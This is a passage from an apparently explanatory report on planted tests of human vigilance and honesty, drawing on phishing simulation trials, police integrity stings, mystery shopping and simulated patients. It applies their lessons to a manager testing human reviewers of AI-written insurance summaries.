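| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
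| Training link next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once and warning | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Training link next day and warning | 135 | 20.0% | 0.0% |

Employees who saw the training page at once did better than the control group, mainly because fewer of them fell for all three emails, but they clicked on links about as often as the control group. The warning reduced both clicks and entered passwords. Lain and colleagues compared the warning directly with the immediate training page and found no significant difference in entered passwords, but employees who got the warning clicked less. Adding the page to the warning brought no further benefit. Training the next day worked as well as training on the spot, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people learn best at the moment of failure.

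The groups are small without the employees who never failed. In the control group, 7.9% is ten people, and in the group with the immediate page, 0.7% is one person. In the last row of the table, two measures together look worse in the middle column than either alone, which gives an idea of how much of the variation is noise.

The chocolates made no difference. Among untrained employees who could win them, 26% fell for at least one email, compared with 25% of the control group, and they did not report more phishing either. Few of the people interviewed afterwards remembered the offer, and one objected to it: "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing." A bigger prize might have worked better, but plain feedback may be more useful than prizes. In the first ETH trial, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more emails than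 others. The comparison was imperfect, because the group without positive feedback included some people who had only ever reported harmless emails.

The interviews help explain why the content of the training mattered so little. The researchers spoke to 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Almost all of these remembered the training page, but hardly any had read it, because they were busy or had closed it as soon as they realised the email was a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the advice. Most could describe the signs of a phishing email but did not have them in mind while working through a full inbox, and they valued the occasional reminder.

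Lain and colleagues conclude that the tests work by reminding people to be careful. Both the training page and the warning did this, and the interviews also suggest this explanation. But no group received only a message saying that they had clicked on a test email, without a lesson or a threat. The warning and the delayed training also involved the employee's manager, so worry about looking bad could explain some of the improvement. The trial shows most directly that telling people they have failed, whether through training or a warning, is better than telling them nothing.

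A reminder that wears off would also help explain why the trials disagree. The second ETH trial sent emails at least two weeks apart and found an effect. The San Diego trial sent them about once a month and found a small effect. The first ETH trial sent them roughly every two months and found no benefit. Lain and colleagues suggest that the effect had faded by the time the next email arrived. This explanation rests on three trials that differed in many other ways, and it can't explain why the trained employees in the first trial did worse than the others.

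### What one click does to the next

A few people fail phishing tests repeatedly. Perhaps failing without consequences teaches them that clicking is harmless. If so, an organisation should change what happens after a failure. Or they may just be prone to clicking, like the hurried reviewers in the example above, and the organisation would do better to give them stronger technical protection or less work.

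Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate the two with records from an American university. They had 192,840 observations, each one fake email sent to one employee, covering 19,341 people and 17 emails from 2016 to 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

Comparing each person only with themselves removes stable differences between people, but on these data it gives the absurd result that a click makes the next click 8.8 points less likely. This result is an artifact of the arithmetic. Someone who clicked on exactly one of ten emails did not click on the other nine, so the click appears to have made them less likely to click.

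Hydari and colleagues therefore made two other adjustments. One deals with the fact that an employee's past affects both whether they click now and whether they click later. It gives each observation a weight, which for a single email is:

weight = (chance of what the person did, ignoring their record) ÷ (chance of what the person did, given their record)

Suppose an employee's job and the email suggest a 12% chance of clicking, but the employee's good record lowers it to 8%. If they click anyway, the observation counts 1.5 times. The weights for successive emails are multiplied together. In the weighted data, people who clicked and people who did not have similar histories. The other adjustment adds each person's general characteristics, such as their job and whether they clicked on the first email they received.

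With neither adjustment, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage points. The increase was 9.8 points with only the weights, 1.4 with only the personal information, and 7.1 with both. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the plausible limits, since no list of personal details can capture everything that makes someone prone to clicking. If the truth is near the lower limit, close to nine tenths of the apparent habit comes from differences between people, not from the earlier click.

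Even the upper figure does not show that training backfires. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, and the university had no comparison group that clicked but saw no page, so the estimate combines the effects of clicking and of the page. The page itself might have increased later clicking or reduced it.

The researchers also compared the training pages. When a page had none of the features they looked for, a click raised the chance of the next click by 6.2 points. The increase fell to 1.3 points when the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and to 0.1 points when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Marking up a copy of the email to show the clues, a very common kind of lesson, seemed to make things slightly worse.

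There were only 17 pages, and each came with its own email, so it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email. Pages about emotions and shortcuts always followed emails that played on curiosity, and people who clicked on those emails were less likely to click again anyway. The emails, rather than the pages, may therefore explain the lower rate of repeat clicks. San Diego's randomised comparison is better evidence about marked-up copies, and it found them neither clearly better nor clearly worse than general advice.

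Hydari and colleagues also found that clicking on one simulated phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no tricks, and by 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. People seem to keep falling for the same tricks, so a reviewer who misses a wrong date may need another wrong date more than a new kind of error. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty reassures people that clicking is safe. But employees chose how long to stay, and those who stayed longest may have been the ones who found phishing hardest to recognise.

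### Fake emails and real attacks

Nearly all of this research measures how people respond to further fake emails. Organisations care about responses to real ones, which might differ. The security team in San Diego had to set its filters to let the fake emails through, so staff saw messages that the system might otherwise have stopped. Employees may also learn the style of the tests, or stop taking them seriously. One person in the second ETH trial was sure that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway. Another, who had failed twice, believed that the only phishing emails that arrived at work were tests.

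Evidence about actual attacks is scarce. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that take training seriously probably take passwords, updates and filters seriously too, so the training may not have been the cause.

Staff in the first ETH trial did catch real attacks, though the researchers did not credit training for this. In the trial's last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced the reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails. One employee who spots an attack can therefore protect many who would miss it, and the same could be true of AI review. If a reviewer reports that the AI has confused the date of an accident with the date of the claim, the company can search all the AI's other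 summaries for the same mistake.

Suspicion also led employees to report harmless emails. Over the whole 15 months, they reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment, and 3,531 of them were harmless. None of the four trials established whether trained staff became more likely to distrust genuine emails. A reminder to be careful may only make staff more suspicious of all emails.

### Choosing among the four purposes

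For measurement, a single catch rate means little by itself because the result depends so strongly on the item. The San Diego trial suggests giving different groups the same items in a different order. If half of the insurance reviewers get error A in March and error B in June, and the other half get them in reverse order, the manager can tell a change in the reviewers from a difference between the errors. Measuring the effect of a lesson takes more people than most companies have. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A company with 30 reviewers would have to plant many items for each of them, and even then it might detect only a large improvement.

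Teaching is the hardest purpose to defend on this evidence. If planted lessons helped the insurance reviewer as much as they helped staff in San Diego, a reviewer who now misses five bad summaries a week would miss about four and a half. The gain might be larger because checking is the reviewer's job, whereas for a nurse with a full inbox it is an interruption. The students in the spacecraft experiment also improved greatly after practising with an aid that failed, but they practised in a session set aside for it. Since a lesson the next day worked as well as one on the spot, the manager can save up a day's misses and go through them with the reviewer in paid time without making the lessons less effective.

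The phishing trials are more promising as evidence on keeping people attentive, provided that the interval is short. They do not show that the reminder has to be a trick. A message at the start of a shift might work as well, and it is easy enough to try first. Help at the moment of decision may work better than either. In the first ETH trial, the company put a short warning above the fake emails for a random third of its staff and a detailed one for another third. These groups clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times, while the group that saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. Because the warnings appeared only on the fake emails, some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, this effect is many times larger than that of any lesson. If an insurer can automatically highlight dates in the summary that differ from those on the claim form, it should do that before it plants false dates.

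The case for deterrence is the least certain. For six weeks, a mild threat worked at least as well as a lesson, but it also served as a reminder, and most of the people who received it had failed through inattention. A threat may have more effect on a reviewer who knowingly approves summaries without opening the claim form, because that reviewer is making a choice, but phishing trials provide little evidence about such choices.

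## Choosing whom to test, and what police integrity tests show

Companies usually send fake phishing emails to everyone, so they rarely have to decide whom to test. Police forces have to decide whether to test officers at random or only those they already suspect, and they have argued about this for decades. They also provide most of the evidence on whether planted tests deter people who know they are doing wrong, a question the phishing trials barely addressed.

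### Building and running a test

Charles Campisi, who ran the Internal Affairs Bureau of the New York police, explained its methods to a South African audience in 2003. Newham's *Preventing Police Corruption* describes the session. In one of Campisi's examples of a random test, a map of complaints suggested that officers were stealing property near a certain hospital. The bureau filled a bag with a local newspaper, a half-read book, some shopping coupons and some cash. An undercover officer dressed as a nurse handed it to a passing policeman, as though someone had just left it at the hospital. The test was whether he would hand in everything or keep the cash. The bureau had chosen the place because of the complaints, but it did not know which officer would walk by. It included the newspaper and coupons because most officers who receive a "lost" wallet stuffed with money quickly suspect a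 test.

Targeted tests take longer. When the bureau suspected particular officers of theft, it would rent an apartment for a few weeks and have two undercover officers pose as a married couple. The two came and went until the neighbours took them for ordinary tenants, and they staged several domestic disputes that the police could settle quickly. On the last call, the officers who responded found the woman apparently assaulted and the man gone. She then made an excuse to leave an officer alone with cash and valuables while a camera recorded what happened.

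Before a test, investigators visit the site at different times of day to see who might be watching, including plain-clothes colleagues. They also inform prosecutors, who advise them on the law of entrapment. If other police arrest the undercover officer along with the suspect, both go to the cells, so that the suspect does not find out about the test. The bureau prefers not to tell officers that they have passed. Those who fail learn about the test when investigators present the evidence. A crime leads to prosecution, and a breach of regulations leads to discipline or training.

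Other countries require more outside approval. *Testing the Integrity of Police Officers* (Mandić and Djordjević, 2016) compared several systems to inform a new Serbian law. In Czechia, a prosecutor had to approve each test, and the department that ran it did not evaluate the result. In London, the head of the force approved ordinary surveillance, but independent commissioners had to approve more intrusive methods. Romanian investigators wrote a plan with at least two scenarios, listed the money and equipment they would use, and afterwards wrote a report proposing disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

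Even experienced units make basic mistakes. The *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001), from New York City's official monitor, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, describes a review of tests from 1998 and 1999. Investigators often had no recording, because the equipment failed or nobody had tried to make one. The insurance manager can easily avoid this by saving the original summary, the altered version and the time the reviewer approved it.

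### From New York to Romania

New York's Knapp Commission had more success with undercover stings than with traditional investigations, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*, a chapter from an inquiry into whether federal agencies should adopt the method. The city's police then began testing officers regularly. After another inquiry, the Mollen Commission, uncovered a new corruption scandal in the early 1990s, the department set up the bureau that Campisi later ran.

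New South Wales modelled its tests largely on New York's in the 1990s but tested only officers under suspicion. Victoria and London introduced tests in 1998. Prenzler and Ronken surveyed Australia's eight police agencies for *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (2001) and found that three were running targeted tests and two more were planning them. None had random tests, except for drugs and alcohol. The Parliament of Australia notes that Western Australia's anti-corruption commission had the power to conduct random integrity tests, though it was unclear whether it ever had. Mandić and Djordjević's statement that Australia prohibits such tests is therefore too sweeping.

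Until 2011, Romania's interior minister authorised integrity tests by secret order, which drew criticism during the country's integration into the European Union. A law passed that year made the method public and prohibited testers from provoking anyone into an offence.

### What the failure rates mean

Few police forces publish their results. The table shows the main figures available. The 2002 figures come from Baker and McGinty (2010), who reported in the *New York Times* on internal police documents obtained by a civil liberties group. The rest come from U4, which drew them from earlier studies. KPMG, an accounting firm hired by the city's monitor to review the programme, produced the 1996 figures.

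| Programme | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 review, random | 355, involving 762 officers | No criminal failures, 7 procedural |
| New York, 1996 review, targeted | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural |
| New York, 2002, all tests | 486 | 54 failures: 15 criminal, 36 procedural, 3 supervisory |
| New South Wales, 1996–1999, targeted | 90 | 37% failed; 51 criminal charges |
| Romania, 2007–2010, both kinds | 118, involving 136 employees | 38 people failed, 31 of them charged with corruption |
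| Romania, 2011–2013, both kinds | 206, involving 239 employees | 16% failed |

KPMG concluded that random testing in New York did not justify its cost. 29% of the targeted tests ended in failure, compared with 2% of the random ones, but two equally good programmes could easily produce such a gap.

Suppose that 2% of a force's officers would steal from a crime scene, and that a staged burglary catches three quarters of the thieves who attend it. If the force chooses officers at random, 1.5% will fail. Now suppose it uses complaints to choose a group in which 40% are thieves. With the same staged burglary, 30% of the group will fail. The test is no better at catching thieves, and the failure rate is higher only because the group contains more of them. If the force dropped random testing because of these results, it would never test thieves who had drawn no complaints.

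A low failure rate is also hard to interpret. Campisi, who thought corrupt officers were rare, used 1% as an illustration. At that rate, about eight of the 762 officers in KPMG's sample would have been prone to serious misconduct, but none of them committed a crime during a test. There may have been fewer than eight, but the random tests were also worse than the targeted ones. According to DCAF, officers were alone in only 18% of New York's random tests in the first half of 1996, compared with 67% of the targeted ones, and few people steal in front of a colleague. Investigators rated 36% of the targeted tests as highly complex, but only 3% of the random ones.

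A failure rate also depends on which tests are counted. In New South Wales, 27% of the operations ended in a pass and 37% in a failure, so the failure rate was 58% among those with a clear result. The rest were inconclusive, abandoned or passed on for further investigation. Nearly half of the 51 charges were against civilians or police staff who were not officers, so the total is not a count of corrupt officers.

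New York's figures are inconsistent. The internal report for 2002 lists 486 tests, but Campisi said in 2003 that the bureau conducted about 1,000 a year, with 12 or 13 criminal failures. He may have been counting officers rather than tests, since each random test in KPMG's sample involved about two officers. This is hard to check, because only 3 of the 16 annual reports that Baker and McGinty examined gave the numbers of both tests and failures. Campisi told them he left the numbers out to create the impression that any encounter could be a test.

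### Do the tests deter misconduct?

Campisi's secrecy follows from a theory of deterrence. DCAF cites research showing that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, so a force can benefit from making tests seem common. This seems to have worked in New York. Campisi said that officers in a Columbia University survey generally believed the bureau ran about 6,000 tests a year. The real number was about 1,000. In a force of 55,000, someone who believed the higher figure would expect a test about once every nine years, when the actual rate was about once every 55 years.

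But officers can believe the tests happen and still steal. To show that testing deters misconduct, a force would need evidence that misconduct fell because of it, and the available measures are all indirect.

Romania's failure rate on integrity tests fell from 28% to 16%, which U4 reports as a possible sign of prevention. But the later period began in the year the law prohibited provocation. If testers had been pushing people into offences and then stopped, fewer people would have failed even if nobody had become more honest. The mix of random and targeted tests may also have changed.

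Complaints are a better measure because they concern ordinary work. Campisi said complaints of serious misconduct and corruption in New York had halved in ten years, even though the force had grown by 42%. But the department had also rebuilt its internal investigations and introduced drug testing over the same period. As a rough comparison, Baker and McGinty's figures show that drug cases fell from 653 in 1993 to 213 in 2008, while cases involving stolen property rose from 367 to 394. A planted bag of cash tempts officers to steal, so any strong deterrent effect should have shown up in the theft cases. Theft cases per officer may still have fallen as the force grew, but drug cases fell much further.

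New York's police had used integrity tests since the Knapp Commission, yet Campisi acknowledged that the Mollen Commission found worse corruption twenty years later. Nobody knows how much testing the police did in between, so this is weak evidence that the tests fail to deter corruption, but it does show that having a programme is not enough to prevent it.

In Moldova, a law allowing undercover tests of public officials took effect in August 2014. Officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the seven and a half months before then (about 2 a month) and 158 in the four and a half months after (about 35 a month). DCAF says that reports of attempted bribery also rose substantially in New York after testing, but gives no figures. Neither DCAF nor U4 says whether officers began to hand in more lost property, an obvious measure for tests involving planted wallets and bags.

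The jump in Moldova is too large and sudden to dismiss, but training may explain part of it. The authorities had told officials about the tests in advance and held 472 training sessions on how to respond to a bribe. An official who reports a stranger's offer may also still take money from people he knows. Similarly, some traffic police in Hungary reportedly began to demand bribes from more foreign drivers, because foreigners were less likely to be undercover testers.

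A controlled trial could settle some of this, but U4's review cites none. A police force could introduce tests in randomly chosen districts a year before the others, then compare complaints, reported bribes and property handed in. But officers talk to each other and move between districts, so fear of the tests would spread to the control group. Complaints might rise only because the public had begun to trust the police to deal with them. As long as forces hide how many tests they run, outsiders can't tell whether more testing leads to less corruption.

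### Ordinary opportunities and entrapment

Entrapment law varies by country, but one simple rule covers most design decisions. The tester may offer an opportunity that the job would ordinarily bring, but must leave the person free to refuse it and must not induce an act the person would not otherwise have committed. Campisi described New York's version of the rule as allowing investigators to provide an opportunity for a crime but not to entice or coerce anyone into it. Australian officials told their parliament's inquiry that a test must give its subject an equal opportunity to pass or fail.

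The test with the nurse and the bag satisfies this rule, because people do hand lost property to the police and the officer can pass by doing routine paperwork. Suppose instead that the nurse says nobody will count the money, urges the officer to take half of it, and asks again after he refuses. If he gives in, the investigators learn what he does under pressure from a persistent stranger, which is not what they set out to test. The size of the temptation matters too. A traffic officer who turns down the usual bribe every week might accept one worth a year's salary, but hardly any driver would offer that much.

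A test can be unlawful even if it avoids inducement. In 2015 Moldova's constitutional court struck down parts of the country's testing law, partly because the rules for starting a test failed to protect the presumption of innocence. Mandić and Djordjević argued that Serbian courts should treat evidence from such tests as illegally obtained, because Serbia's new law did not require approval from a prosecutor or a judge.

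Planting a false accident date is unlikely to raise a question of criminal entrapment, but the rule is still useful to the insurance manager. If the AI sometimes gets dates wrong, a wrong date is an ordinary opportunity to make a mistake. A confident explanation from the AI is also fair, because real errors often come with one. But if a supervisor sends a message saying "I've checked this one, just approve it", a reviewer who obeys is being loyal to a colleague, and the manager learns nothing about how well that reviewer checks AI output. Raising the day's quota shortly before planting an error has the same problem, unless the manager wants to measure the quota's effect and accepts responsibility for the result.

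### The case for random tests, and the objections

Prenzler and Ronken end their article with the theoretical case for random testing as a "behavioural audit". A financial auditor similarly inspects a sample of the accounts without accusing the bookkeeper of anything. A behavioural audit is most valuable where complaints are least likely to reveal wrongdoing. As Campisi pointed out, corruption usually involves two guilty parties, neither of whom wants to report the other, and a theft from a crime scene may have no witnesses. Random tests can also reach officers who think they are too clever to become suspects.

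Police managers are less keen on the idea. *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* (2006) reports a survey of 114 managers, mostly Australian, at an executive training course. When the suspected misconduct was serious, they strongly supported targeted tests and moderately supported random ones, but they were divided over both when it was less serious. They strongly supported drug and alcohol testing, perhaps because a drug test detects something an officer has already done, while an integrity test creates the opportunity for an offence. These managers were more likely to order the tests than to face them, though U4 mentions a study of officers in Victoria that also found wide acceptance of targeted testing.

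The most common objection to random tests is that they take too many resources. Each one needs actors, equipment and planning, and it keeps an honest officer away from real crime. In Hungary, 8,830 tests over ten years led to 137 criminal or administrative proceedings, or about one for every 64 tests, and most of those caught were junior. Supporters reply that the number of people caught leaves out anyone who was deterred. This is true, but when nobody has measured the deterrence, people can use this argument to justify any level of spending. The Mollen Commission's more practical answer was to concentrate random tests on the units with the highest risk of corruption.

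Officers may also recognise the tests. New York's monitor found that the random scenarios had become too routine, and the police replied that even an easily recognised test was a meaningful deterrent. That is only partly convincing. An officer who spots a test will behave well during it and may remember that the bureau is active, but if every test looks the same, officers also learn which situations are not tests, and a corrupt officer can steal more confidently in those.

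The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that random testing could harm morale, productivity and workplace culture. In New York, some officers reportedly became paranoid about handling valuables, which is part of their job. Honest officers may have reason to worry, because 36 of New York's 54 failures in 2002 were procedural, and an honest officer can fill in a form badly. That casts doubt on the slogan an Australian publicity campaign used to answer such worries, which was that honest officers had nothing to fear. The police in Western Australia predicted that random tests might hurt day-to-day morale without weakening officers' commitment to the force.

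Some people object in principle to deceiving employees who have given no grounds for suspicion. The Parliament of Australia committee supported testing the federal police, but said the tests should be based on intelligence, not random. But random selection singles nobody out, whereas a targeted programme lets managers decide who is a suspect. DCAF warns that people can misuse covert tests to discredit their rivals.

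### Random and targeted tests for reviewers

These objections are weaker when the test is a single altered summary, which takes minutes to prepare, does not intrude on anyone's private life and resembles the rest of the reviewer's work. The insurance manager therefore has less reason than a police chief to avoid random tests, and can't find out how many bad summaries the whole department lets through without them.

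For that purpose, every reviewer must have a chance of receiving a planted error at any time of the week, because people may check less carefully on Friday afternoons. In the earlier example of 100 reviewers, a manager who retested only the 18 who had missed an error would think the department's problem was nearly twice as bad as it is. The manager can still test injury claims more often than windscreen repairs if errors in injury claims do more harm, but should report the results for each separately.

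A random test is weak evidence about any one reviewer, since even the careful reviewers in that example miss one error in ten. Targeted tests are for questions about a particular person. Suppose two colleagues report that a reviewer approves summaries without opening the claim forms. The manager should check the document log first, which fits advice prepared for the Council of Europe that integrity tests should be a last resort. If the log shows that the reviewer opens each form for three seconds, the manager could plant a few errors that the reviewer could catch only by reading the form properly.

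Several colleagues should receive the same errors as the person under suspicion. If they miss them too, the errors are too hard or the workload is too high, and the result doesn't support the suspicion. The manager should also write down the reason for the test beforehand and ask someone outside the team to approve it. As in Czechia, the person who runs the test should not judge the result.

New York's three categories of failure can help a manager decide how to respond to a failed test. An honest oversight belongs in none of them, and the manager should not treat it as misconduct. Skipping a required check is a procedural failure, which may call for training, more time or a warning. If most of the team skips the same check, the failure is probably a supervisor's. Misconduct includes knowingly approving a false summary or recording a check that never took place. The manager needs evidence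 of misconduct beyond the failed test.

Police integrity tests have exposed problems with management as well as with individual officers. In New South Wales they identified 96 management issues, and the force responded with a training programme for its regional managers.

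## Making the planted items, and what mystery shopping shows

Police investigators can build a staged burglary around one suspect, but a company that sends mystery shoppers to 200 branches has to give every branch the same test. If one shopper asks for a simple refund and another brings a complicated complaint, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the staff. The insurance manager has the same problem if one reviewer gets a misspelt name and another gets a plausible wrong date.

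### Giving every branch the same test

*Mystery Shopping* (Hesselink and van der Wiele, 2003) describes how five "mystery guests" visited a Dutch employment agency's branches in 2002, posing as job seekers. Each cover story stayed close to the guest's own life, so that the guest could answer unexpected questions. Afterwards the guest filled in a checklist of about 100 items. Some were factual, such as whether staff wore name tags, and others called for judgement, such as how much the employee seemed to know.

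The agency grouped the items into seven categories and gave first contact with staff five times the weight of the branch's appearance. One branch scored 4.43 out of 5 for its interior but only 1 each for first contact and the intake interview. It came last of 22, with an overall score of 1.88. Equal weights would have raised that to about 2.8, so any overall score depends partly on head office's priorities.

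Branches should not know when a visit is coming. Hesselink and van der Wiele also recommend several visits at different hours, so that one bad afternoon does not skew the result. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, advises companies to distribute visits in proportion to their actual business. A fast-food restaurant that does 60% of its business at the drive-through window should get 60% of its visits there.

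The shopper has to pass for an ordinary customer and remember what happened. Wilson, whose work Douglas reviews in *Mystery Shoppers*, recommended that shoppers be neutral rather than aggressive, and that they be trained and have their memory tested. Douglas's own survey of 85 British shoppers suggests that preparation is uneven. Nearly nine in ten had trained online and six in ten had made a practice visit with feedback, but only 6% had gone out with an experienced assessor. About half were sometimes unsure what to put in a report. Agencies check the reports, and 22% of the shoppers had had a client dispute the accuracy of one. Douglas found her volunteers through online message boards, so these percentages may not hold for the whole trade.

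### How far to trust the scores

Morrison, Colman and Preston (1997), in *Mystery customer research*, argued from cognitive psychology that shoppers were likely to make memory errors. Duurland (2017), in *The Reliability of Mystery Shopping Reports*, tested this by secretly studying the shoppers. She sent 94 students, most of them new to the work, to a university service desk. Beforehand, they had ten minutes to read a checklist that included six factual questions about the room, such as how many bells were on the desk and how many crutches were in the area. The correct answers stayed the same throughout the study.

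The students got 62% of these facts right. The score was 71% among those who felt they had enough time to look around and 48% among those who did not. Waiting an hour or a day before filling in the questionnaire made no significant difference. This suggests that the students mostly missed the details during the visit rather than forgetting them later.

Duurland also looked for a halo effect, in which one strong impression affects the other ratings. For about half the students, the employee at the desk pretended not to know the answer to their question. These students also gave the employee lower marks for friendliness, neatness and organisation, averaging 3.66 out of 5 against 4.43 from the other students. Both groups rated the room about the same. Some of the drop may be fair, since an employee who can't find the right information does look disorganised.

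One visit is therefore a poor guide to a branch. Duurland calculated that if each shopper gets a fact right 71% of the time, the majority of nine shoppers will be right 91% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for three shoppers. Both figures assume that shoppers make their mistakes independently, but if the crutches are behind a door, most of the nine will probably miscount them.

Nine visits are also only enough to establish facts that stay the same, whereas service varies from day to day. Finn and Kayandé, cited by Duurland, found that a general judgement about an outlet took at least forty visits, when the average was about three and a half. They also found that individual shoppers provided better data than customers did, so the main weakness is the number of visits. *Mystery Shopping as a Strategic Management Practice in Multi-Site Firms* (Block, Friebel and colleagues, 2022)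 covers three retail chains that paid about 25 to 50 euros a visit. Forty visits would cost them 1,000 to 2,000 euros per shop.

The Dutch agency made 23 visits, about one per branch. Overall scores ranged from 1.88 to 4.43, but nobody could tell how much of that range came from the branch, the guest or the day. The agency still published the scores on its intranet, treated the top branches to a dinner or something similar, and counted the results towards yearly rewards.

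Staff may also recognise the shopper. In Douglas's survey, 63% of shoppers had noticed changes in behaviour that suggested someone had alerted the staff. They had seen notices announcing a visit, watched employees signal to colleagues, and felt that staff were waiting for the "trigger question" that only a mystery shopper would ask. The survey also found that 89% had never been challenged, which Douglas takes as a sign that the method works well. But an employee who recognises a shopper has good reason to say nothing and give better service than usual.

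Bonuses give managers a reason to issue such warnings. Block and colleagues found that supervisors were much more likely to receive a bonus when their shops scored well. The scores varied little and were hardly related to sales. Block and colleagues argue that chains use the visits to enforce a minimum standard that protects the brand. If so, the scores need not predict a shop's own sales.

*Do mystery shoppers really predict customer satisfaction and sales performance?* (Blessing, 2019) also found no substantial correlation between shoppers' scores and customer satisfaction in three service chains. Satisfaction was correlated with sales, so the problem was that the shoppers did not judge the service as customers did. Jones and Firth, whose employer sells mystery shopping, claim the opposite. They describe a clothing retailer where sales grew much faster in high-scoring shops, but they do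 not give the number of shops or rule out other explanations.

In *The role of mystery shopping in the measurement of service performance*, Wilson (1998) studied the views of British managers who commissioned mystery shopping and directors of the agencies that supplied it. Organisations rarely combined the results with their other measures of service, so many companies would not notice if their scores were misleading.

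Planted AI outputs avoid some of these weaknesses because they don't depend on a shopper's memory or sympathy for the person being tested. The manager can give exactly the same altered summary to ten reviewers, and can make forty such summaries cheaply. But the manager still has to choose errors that represent the AI's real ones, and reviewers may still learn to recognise the tests.

### Whether being tested improves service

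A testing programme can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate, provided people work better because they might be tested. The most informative trial, with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, tested whether officers followed a procedure, not whether they were honest. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, sent surveyors to police stations with invented complaints, most often about a stolen phone or suitcase. Local police had a reason to turn complainants away, because their superiors judged them partly on the number of registered crimes.

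The researchers at first wanted only to measure how the police behaved. When they noticed officers discussing the visits animatedly, they randomised the order in which stations received them to test whether the visits themselves had an effect. If the officers agreed to register the complaint, the surveyor revealed the test in time to prevent a false record. If they refused, a supervisor phoned shortly afterwards to reveal it. The police had an assurance that no specific punishment would follow.

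Officers were willing to register the complaint 54% of the time at the first visits. By the last round the figure was close to 75%, according to the American Economic Association's *Can policing be reformed?* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. Officers also became more polite. The starting figure is uncertain because a table in the original paper implies that about 60% of the first complaints went unfiled. A lower starting figure would mean a larger improvement.

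Better recognition of the decoys does not seem to explain the rise. The surveyors thought officers suspected them in 21% of visits in both the first and seventh months. Most stations were at the same stage at the same time, which weakens the design. In the fourth month, for instance, 144 of the 154 visits were fourth visits, which leaves relatively few visits for separating the effect of earlier decoys from that of other changes over time. The researchers measured the effect on later decoys, who brought mostly petty complaints, so it may not extend to every real victim.

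In health care research, trained people called simulated or standardised patients visit doctors with invented symptoms. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, Cheo, Ge and colleagues (2020) sent students posing as patients with a mild cold to 96 small private clinics in Jinan, China. Most of the clinics' doctors earned much of their income by selling medicines, which do little for a cold. After the first round of visits, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the clinics that a mystery shopper audit was coming. Three weeks later, students visited all the clinics again.

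The announcement made doctors less likely to prescribe. Cheo and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a doctor prescribes an unnecessary drug when:

profit > (concern for the patient × the patient's loss) + (concern for reputation × stigma)

Without an audit, the stigma term is zero. Suppose the profit is 10 yuan and the doctor's concern for the patient is worth 8, so the doctor prescribes. If an audit adds a stigma worth 3, the right-hand side comes to 11 and the doctor stops. A colleague whose concern for the patient is worth only 2 still prescribes. Announcing an audit therefore changes the behaviour of people who were already close to doing the right thing.

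The reduction came mainly from over-the-counter medicines and prescription drugs other than antibiotics, although unnecessary antibiotics are the greater danger to public health. Doctors who expected an audit may also have become wary of young strangers with mild colds without changing how they treated anyone else. Cheo and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Östervall in which reminders about antibiotics substantially affected prescribing but audits did not. That fits the evidence from phishing simulations, where a reminder seemed to be as effective as a lesson.

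Latham, Ford and Tzabbar, in *Enhancing employee and organizational performance through coaching based on mystery shopper feedback*, report that performance rose when managers used shoppers' reports to coach their staff, and fell when the programme was cut back and then stopped. Staff were not randomly assigned, but a rise followed by a fall is less likely to be coincidence than a rise alone. The coaching may have contributed more to the improvement than the visits did. The improvement also seems to have depended on the programme continuing, and Wilson had warned that staff can become complacent once the novelty wears off. His later study, *Mystery shopping* (2001), found that staff also need to accept the deception to take the results seriously.

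The officers in Rajasthan knew how to register a complaint, and the doctors in Jinan presumably knew that a cold needs no prescription. Testing made them more willing to do what they could already do. For the insurance manager, this suggests that testing could help with reviewers who skip the claim form, but it isn't evidence that testing would help those who read the form and overlook the wrong date.

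### Easy and hard items

Some errors are much easier to overlook than others. The NIST Phish Scale grades fake emails by their clues, such as spelling mistakes or a threat that an account will close today, and by how well the story fits the recipient's work. An email with few clues and a familiar story is hard to detect. The rating applies only to a particular audience, because a fake invoice that looks routine in the accounts department may look odd to a nurse. A recent warning about the same trick also makes the email easier to detect.

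Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, measured how much a phishing email's resemblance to genuine emails matters. They used experiments in which 818 people each judged 60 emails. Three researchers recorded which of six features each email had, including an offer, an urgent tone, a request for a password and a false sender's address. A statistical program sorted the emails into groups with similar features. One group held all 53 genuine emails and a single phishing email, and the other six held only phishing emails.

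People caught 72% of the phishing emails in the group most like genuine email and 90% in the group least like it. An offer of a prize or help roughly doubled the odds that someone would catch the email, while a false sender address made little difference. About 41% of the emails were phishing and everyone knew that the task was to find them, so catch rates in ordinary work would probably be lower. But errors in AI output are also likely to be harder to catch when they resemble correct content. For example, a summary that gives the day of the phone call as the day of the accident is harder to catch than one that puts the accident ten years before the car was built.

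A manager can therefore change the average failure rate even if the reviewers don't change. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, and the manager plants 100 errors across the department in January and another 100 in June. The table shows January and two possible versions of June.

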